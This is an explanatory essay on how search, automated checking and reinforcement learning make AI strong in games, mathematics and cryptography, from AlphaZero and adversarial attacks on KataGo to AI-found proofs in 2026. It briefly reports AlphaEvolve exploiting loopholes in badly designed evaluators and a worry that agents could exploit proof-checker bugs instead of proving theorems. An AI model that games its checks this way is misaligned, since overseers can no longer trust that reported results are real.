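Silver and colleagues used this algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 100-game matches, their program, AlphaZero, won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, winning 90 games, losing eight and drawing two, and beat an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 games to 40. At chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. The two ran on different hardware, but AlphaZero evidently made up for searching far fewer positions by choosing better ones to examine.

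AlphaZero used one general method to produce three narrow systems. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not take a Go board as input because its inputs describe chess pieces on an eight-by-eight grid. Morris and colleagues accordingly list AlphaZero as narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a program can be both general and strong, but "general" here applies only to the method.

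A general method could still make AI superhuman in many fields if developers applied it to one field after another. The result would be something like Kilov's archipelago of experts. AlphaZero makes this more plausible than Deep Blue did, because it needs only the rules and computing power, while Deep Blue took experts years of work. How widely the method can be applied depends on how many fields have something like the rules of a game.

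### The exchange rate between training and search

A developer can use computing power to train a network or to search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from three by three to nine by nine. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, down to a minimum of one position per move.

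Suppose, for example, that training a program costs $1,000 and its search costs $1.50 per game. Ten times as much training would cost an extra $9,000 and cut the search cost to $0.10, saving $1.40 per game, so it would pay for itself after about 6,400 games. Jones explains that search has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the program for every position that might arise. If the same is true outside games, training is better value for routine work and search is better value for unusual cases.

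Strength also rose smoothly with computation. Over most of the range, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same would happen if the player with twice the computation drew twice as many random numbers and the highest number won, although the match may be a coincidence. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

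*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similarly regular gains in Connect Four and Pentago. These are all small games with simple rules, so the exchange rate may differ elsewhere.

### Strong chess without look-ahead

If training can replace search, a network might play well without looking ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million chess games that people had played online and used Stockfish to score every legal move in every position, for a total of 15.3 billion scores. They then trained networks to predict the scores. A network scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score without examining any replies.

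The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. It had learned to approximate the results of Stockfish's search.

Against other programs on the site, the same network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and keep playing in lost positions where people would resign. The two groups of players are also hard to compare. The ratings in the next table come from a separate tournament among programs and can't be compared with human ratings. The middle column gives the rating of the better of two versions without look-ahead for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program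 built on the same method.

| Program | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | Not tested |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Not tested | 2711 |

Look-ahead added 478 rating points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. A player with a lead that large would expect to score about 93 or 94 percent. Memory therefore replaced much but not all of the search.

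The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch from one plan to another and never deliver checkmate, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the moves in such positions. Training of this kind also requires someone to run the search first to produce the results the network learns, and the researchers note that it is unlikely to produce a player much better than its teacher.

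Networks store some patterns that would take a long search to discover. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, describes a network that recognised a fortress and found the only move that drew. A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even unlimited practice can leave large gaps in a program's skill. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their program trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. This training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

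In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until just before the capture. Even amateurs could beat the attacking program.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. The attacking program was much less successful against two other superhuman Go programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, but people have used the ring trick successfully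 against both.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers. In one of the others, KataGo went through nine rounds of training, each against an attacker that had learned to beat the previous version. The table gives the attackers' win rates in both studies. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 simulations per move.

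| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, with further training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
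| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

Different attackers produced these results, so the rows don't measure how much each defence helped. They do show that more search helped only up to a point. Ten million simulations can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, yet KataGo still lost most of the 50 games at that setting.

Each defence worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on but not against new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that would hardly matter to a human defender. The attacker that won 91 percent of its games exploited a different weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. A third defence, a Go program with a different type of network, also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem comes from self-play, because a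 program that plays only copies of itself may never have a reason to explore certain positions.

KataGo was thus superhuman in the positions that good players usually reach and worse than an amateur in some others. Bhatia's puzzle-solving model similarly failed on easy boards that were missing from its training data. If skill can be this narrow within one game, an AI with a high average score in medicine or law may also fail on cases that a beginner would handle correctly.

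The comparison with people is not quite fair, though, because nobody can make a frozen copy of a grandmaster and play it millions of times to look for weaknesses. Such a search might find some. Wang and colleagues also note that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in KataGo before, although many people had used it since 2019. Such weaknesses matter most where somebody has a reason to look for them, as in fraud or computer security.

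### Language models at chess

General-purpose language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess but play it far worse than specialised programs. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that plays by continuing the written record of a game, without searching. It reached a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess.

Newer models can compare possible moves in writing before choosing one, but this has not made them strong players. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models and gave OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, a rating of 758 against chess engines. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached about 1150 and GPT-5.5 about 1120 in another test, roughly the level of a casual player. Newer models have since replaced both. These ratings and GPT-3.5's come from different opponents and conditions, so they do not prove that the older model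 was stronger.

One likely reason is that the models lose track of the board. A model whose notes put a bishop on the wrong square will examine impossible moves and overlook real threats. The chess news site Chessdom reported in 2025 that models in Google's Game Arena played from text alone, with no tools and no software to check that moves were legal. The model o3 won the exhibition. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a significant improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, but the results come from language models playing one another, so they do not show how the models compare with people.

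A language model can play chess much better with a specialised network. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that contains a network from the chess engine Leela. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen's rating was 2697. Without the Leela network, the language model's rating was 514 and it lost all 32 of its games. The Leela network alone had a rating of 2987, so adding the language model weakened the play, although it allowed the system to explain moves in words. An ordinary language model that can run software could also become superhuman at chess by consulting Stockfish, but Stockfish would be doing the search.

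*LLM CHESS* concludes that the models' strong reasoning in other fields has not carried over to chess. This is evidence against easy transfer, although a brilliant mathematician may also be a poor chess player. Chess has plentiful data and a perfect checker, so the results also suggest that these are not enough unless developers use them in training. Developers have had more reason to train general-purpose models on mathematics and programming.

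### The conditions games provide

AlphaZero's developers gave it the exact rules of each game, so it could look many moves ahead without making a mistake about the resulting position. Most fields have no such rules. If a model of a business negotiation predicted each step correctly 95 percent of the time, its chance of getting 20 steps right would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Prediction is also uncertain in some games. In Werewolf, which Google has added to its Game Arena, players talk to one another to find the enemies hidden among them. The rules determine who wins but not how a player will respond to an accusation.

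DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves well enough to search without being given the rules of chess or Go. But it learned from millions of games in which software applied the real rules and determined who had won.

Practice in games also requires almost nothing beyond computing power. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess during nine hours of training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Losing did no harm, and the result of each game was certain. A hospital cannot try millions of treatments on its patients, and the results of treatment are much less certain. Programming is closer to a game, because a computer can run software thousands of times and score it with tests, but software can pass every test and still fail when people use it.

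## Generating many answers and checking them

Few problems outside games have exact rules, but many have answers that a computer can check. For these, a developer can have a language model write many answers to the same question and keep one that passes. How well this works depends on how often the model is right and how often the checker is wrong.

### What more attempts can achieve

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

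pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of including a correct answer, and 500 have a chance of over 99 percent. With a perfect checker, a developer could almost always get a correct answer from this model, if the answer is worth the cost of the extra attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. One model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt at each.

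The formula predicts a much larger gain if the model had a 0.159 chance of repairing each fault. Five attempts would have repaired 58 percent of the faults, and 250 would have repaired practically all of them. The faults evidently varied a great deal in difficulty, and the model had almost no chance on many of them. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, much as accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of training data.

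They also gave models mathematics problems and compared ways of choosing an answer without a checker. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the models found the right answer to more than 95 percent of the problems at least once. But when the final answer was the most common one, or was chosen using another model's scores, accuracy stopped improving after several hundred attempts. We would expect this if scaling search makes AI superhuman only in narrow tasks, although models in 2024 were also much worse at judging their own work than models are now.

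Current models do much of their searching inside one long solution, and how much this helps depends on the knowledge they already contain. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, for example, reasoning at length helped much more with facts the models had stored than with facts they had not.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Suppose that the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts at the problem with a *p* of 0.01, about 100 answers will be right, and the checker will accept them all. It will also accept 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers. An accepted answer is therefore right only about half the time. In general, if the checker accepts a share *f* of wrong answers,

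chance that an accepted answer is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that the checker will accept an answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right. The table shows how the result depends on the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the checker.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 0.01% of wrong answers |
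|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can be almost useless for hard ones. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the checker must accept far fewer than one in 10,000 wrong answers for the accepted answers to be reliable.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied repeated attempts at programming problems, where tests usually miss some errors. Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that passed the tests, so even with unlimited attempts they could not match the accuracy of one attempt by a sufficiently strong model. If wrong answers did harm, the best number of attempts was sometimes below ten.

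### AlphaEvolve's loop

When a checker gives a score instead of just pass or fail, each attempt can build on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works this way. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores any program the system produces. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of earlier programs and their scores. In each round, it puts some of the better ones in a language model's context window with a request for improvements. It then scores the new programs and adds promising ones to the database.

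The loop uses memory in two ways. The database records what has worked so far, and the model's weights hold what the model learned from code and research papers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the loop ends when a program reaches a preset score or when researchers step in to study what the loop has found.

One test was to find ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices, and a method Volker Strassen discovered in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 and matched it for 38.

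DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in other areas of mathematics. It reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. In one improvement, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touched a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. A computer can check this by calculating the distance between the spheres in all 175,528 pairs of outer spheres.

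A match with the known answer is hard to interpret, because that answer may already be the best possible or the model may have read it during training. An improvement on the known answer is better evidence that the search itself produced the result.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve suits problems where the goal is to find an object with good numerical properties, and was not designed as a general solver. It can improve its search method as well as the object, and it often found different methods for different phases of a search. It also exploited loopholes in badly designed evaluators. If an evaluator tested a condition at only some points, the system might find an object that broke the condition everywhere between them.

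AlphaEvolve can find a faster way to multiply matrices, but it cannot show that no faster way exists, because failing to find one doesn't rule out the methods it hasn't tried. Mathematicians use an exponent to describe how quickly the work grows for very large matrices. The school method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by 2³, or 8. Strassen's method lowered the exponent to about 2.81. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that it can go no lower. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had not expected proving this kind of limit to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open question in the field. A search for such a proof needs a way to check arguments as well as algorithms.

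### Answers from the library and new proofs

Retrieval is easy to mistake for discovery. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. Retrieving them was still useful, because a solution may be in a paper that uses different terms and never mentions Erdős.

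A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but it also can't check whether the proof is new. The timeline on Lean's website records that in the same month mathematicians resolved Erdős problem 707 with a counterexample, using a language model to write the proof's Lean code. Lean confirmed that the counterexample worked, but Marshall Hall had published one in 1947, before Erdős posed the problem.

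Seven months later, OpenAI resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Williams describes as the first somewhat famous problem to be solved by a language model. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. The problem's fame is evidence that the proof was new, because mathematicians had worked on it for decades and would probably have noticed a published solution. Few people may ever have looked for a solution to one of Erdős's obscure problems, so a published one could more easily have been missed.

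### How the searches of 2026 worked

Some of the results that followed needed a lot of human guidance, and others needed almost none. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis over months of repeated work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge credited Claude with an essential late suggestion but directed the search himself, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one that might let two ideas combine. A proof checker could not have chosen those areas.

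Memory also mattered. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Few people, if any, know that much number theory well enough to use it. When Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical writing, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages.

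In an earlier attempt, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude instead found a new result about the zeros of the function it concerns. Anthropic's annotated record shows that one Claude agent kept its working in files while other Claude agents acted as referees. Such referees cost little to run but may miss the same errors as the agent whose work they check, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from independent experts. Two Anthropic mathematicians later examined the work, and another employee and Claude translated it into Lean.

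OpenAI gave its model much less guidance for the hundreds of results it released on October 6. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that finding even approximate answers to many optimisation problems is very hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz found that the proof relies on a strange new kind of code, unlike the two that researchers usually use. This suggests that the model did more than assemble familiar pieces.

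The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. It holds that if such a polynomial has low degree and its output varies by more than a trivial amount, at least one input must noticeably affect that output. This implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that the company's research system found the proof using several copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) adds that the system found it on the third day of a run.

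An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated December 4. Two spaces have the same topology if a reversible continuous map connects them, and the same smooth structure if the map and its inverse also have no creases or infinitely steep points. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. To disprove it, the model had to construct a space with the sphere's topology and find an invariant that differed between it and the sphere. An invariant here is a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces with the same smooth structure.

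*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that the model's proof follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop and uses invariants that Morrison and two colleagues had defined in earlier papers. The tools were therefore available to anyone who could combine them. Memory and search seem to have contributed in different proportions here than in the Unique Games proof, where the code was apparently not in the literature.

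FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with exact answers, checks an answer only after a model submits it. The model can run calculations to test parts of its solution, but it must decide which answer to give. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, the hardest set, and solved the only problem in it that no AI had solved before. The best score in July 2025 was about 5 percent. Unlike the results of Brown and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's result shows a model choosing well without being told which of its answers was right.

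### What the proof checkers established

Mathematicians have long had to rely on one another to find errors. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls discussing an attempted proof of the conjecture in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. PSI released a complete Lean version of the new proof, which makes a hidden error much less likely. Human experts have also worked through the proof.

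For a proof as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis, nearly everything depends on the checker. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics describe four checks:

1. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in the library before the proof existed.
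2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the one in the library.
4. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The fourth check guards against a fault in Lean itself. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people used them to find several in Lean and other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent do so without being asked. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

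If two checkers each accept 1 percent of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.01 percent. By the earlier formula, on a problem with a *p* of 0.01, adding the second checker raises the chance that an accepted answer is right from 50 to 99 percent. However, adding proof checkers does not help if someone has misstated the theorem, because they will all check the same wrong statement.

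Readers also need to know exactly which claims a checker has covered. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes one counterexample to the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it. The Lean proof does not cover the claim in OpenAI's papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, or the argument based on Morrison's invariants. Morrison has begun translating that argument into Lean and has invited anyone to set their AIs to work on it.

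A written proof may not match its Lean version. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Lean proof can still be valid in such a case, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

Only some of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean proofs. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticises OpenAI for spreading 372 results over 719 documents, failing to credit earlier ideas properly and including errors serious enough to justify retraction. These complaints do not affect the theorems that Lean has confirmed, but they suggest that the model's output was less reliable without such checks.

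### An attack on a signature scheme

Some answers outside mathematics are also easy to check. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

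Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps an attacker needs to break it. Halving a key's strength therefore reduces the attacker's work by far more than half. A drop from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

The comparison with people is unusually good because experts had been looking for this kind of weakness. But cryptography is close to mathematics, and its attacks are relatively easy to check. Researchers can verify the argument, calculate how many steps the attack needs and try it on smaller keys. The HAWK result therefore shows that the method extends to a neighbouring field, but it provides little evidence about fields such as management or history.

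### Breadth or the reach of cheap checking?

Many people who follow mathematics and AI did not expect this progress. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Williams considers whether the result is a sign of approaching superintelligence or whether the ability behind it extends little beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In the second case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

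An invented example shows why the effects of better judgement and better checking are hard to tell apart. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, and a model chooses each step correctly half the time. Its chance of getting the whole proof right is 0.5³⁰, so it would need about a billion attempts on average. If its judgement improved so that it chose correctly 90 percent of the time, it would need about 24. But if a checker could tell after each step whether the choice was right, the model would need only about 60 choices to complete the proof, with no improvement in judgement.

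Lean is only partly a checker of this kind. It can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but it can't show whether that result will help prove the theorem. Most true statements about numbers are useless for proving the Riemann hypothesis. A model that finds a long proof must be good at recognising promising ideas, or have help from a person who is. Much of a lawyer's or an engineer's work is also recognising promising ideas without a quick test, so a model's skill at this supports the broad outcome more than its proof passing the final check does.

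That support depends on how the model learned its judgement. If it learned by seeing which of millions of attempted proofs passed a checker, its judgement may work only in mathematics. The number of results doesn't settle this. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different. The timing suggests that similar improvements led to both proofs, in which case the two together are little more evidence about other fields than either one alone.

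Language models could also make it easy to check arguments that Lean can't read. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it, although another mathematician had been reading it for months. If models can find mistakes this quickly in a proof written in ordinary prose, they might do the same for legal arguments or engineering plans. But finding a mistake is easier than establishing that there are none, and people don't have agreed standards for judging a business plan as they do for a mathematical argument.

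A better test is work within mathematics that can't be checked easily. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI might "solve" mathematics in the way people say it has solved chess and Go. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs were always a stand-in for the real aim, human understanding, and wants mathematicians to give more credit for explanations that show where ideas come from. No program can check whether an explanation does this.

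AI has had mixed results in making its proofs understandable to people. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs from the same day by how well people have digested them, from a readable paper down to the Riemann proof, which exists only as code. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that it was impossible to read without an AI's help. The model behind such a paper found a proof that had eluded experts, but a competent graduate student could have improved its explanation, even though both tasks involved the same subject and much of the same training data. We would expect this gap if checking drove much of the progress, because proofs are easier to check than explanations.

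The gap may be partly due to effort, since OpenAI could have asked for clearer papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians used AI models to simplify one of the October proofs, which concerns exceptional zeros of functions related to prime numbers. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model and said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally starts by asking a model to explain an AI paper's main ideas instead of reading the paper directly.

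## Training on the results of search, and whether the gains carry over

After a search has produced thousands of checked answers, a developer can train the model on the good ones so that it finds such answers in fewer attempts. AlphaZero learned from its own searches in much the same way. For language models, this training requires tasks with a checker, most of which are in mathematics and programming. If the skills a model learns there also help in law or medicine, training in a few fields with inexpensive checks could make AI superhuman in many. Otherwise, each field will need its own training tasks.

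### From many attempts to one

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores instead of from examples to copy. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
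4. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

A widely used algorithm called GRPO sets how strongly to reinforce each answer:

strength = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The average and standard deviation are calculated from the answers to one problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a strength of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and every strength is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model learns nothing from such a problem, although it is the kind the model most needs to learn.

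This training lets a model quickly recall what it previously had to search for. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 20 attempts and needs a checker to spot the right one. If training raises its chance to one in two, it needs only two attempts on average instead of 20. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which the model before this training used three methods in 16 attempts. The trained model used one of them, based on binary search, all 16 times. The choice of method was now in its weights, so it no longer had to search among methods.

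The tasks a model practises depend on what somebody can check. For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 40,000 mathematics problems, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science problems, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 exercises in following instructions. They selected the science problems from a set of 274,000, keeping only those for which another AI model's answer matched the one in the original source. This removed unreliable answers but also problems too hard for that model. In the instruction exercises, a program could check whether an essay had three paragraphs but could not judge its quality.

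### New abilities or more reliable ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more likely to appear. It compares trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

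An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem on 30 percent of attempts and the second on 2 percent. The trained model solves the first on 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 16 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

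Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model reached the right answer to 25 of the hardest, and at least one solution was properly reasoned for 24 of those. They conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. But they found that models trained to copy a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that their base models could not.

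The conclusion matters less in fields without a checker, where users gain something new if training turns a rare right answer into the model's first answer. Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution.

Other researchers found that longer or more carefully designed training does add abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a project called ProRL in which long training let a model solve some difficult programming problems and unfamiliar tasks that it previously could not, although progress stalled on others. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that the ProRL model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps with 16 answers per problem, and started improving again when they raised the number to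 512. The formula for GRPO may explain this, because a model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers are wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the chance that every answer is wrong is 85 percent with 16 answers and 0.6 percent with 512.

*Scaling Up RL* reports gains in all five practice areas after about 16,000 hours of GPU time, including 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. But it measured average scores and did not test whether the base model could match them given hundreds of attempts. Part of the gain on puzzles came from the model learning to mark its answers in the required way.

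The clearest case of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. On one type of puzzle, a model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help.

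Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched back to pass-or-fail scoring. For another 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly and eventually reached 100 percent. The same approach failed on a harder type of puzzle, where the model never wrote a complete solution to learn from.

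Three studies from 2026 found smaller effects or none. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score with one attempt from 37.7 to 54.6 percent but did not change its score with 64 attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training on mathematics usually reduced the share of mathematics problems a model could solve in 1,024 attempts, but raised it on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved.

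*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) tested agents on questions that need two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Training made five of the 100 questions newly solvable and one unsolvable. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time.

| Task | Attempts allowed | Solved before training | Solved after training | Study |
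|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 64 | 77.4% | 77.4% | *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* |
| Questions needing linked searches | 64 | 77% | 81% | Zhai and colleagues |
| BoxNet | 1,024 | 34% | 51% | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
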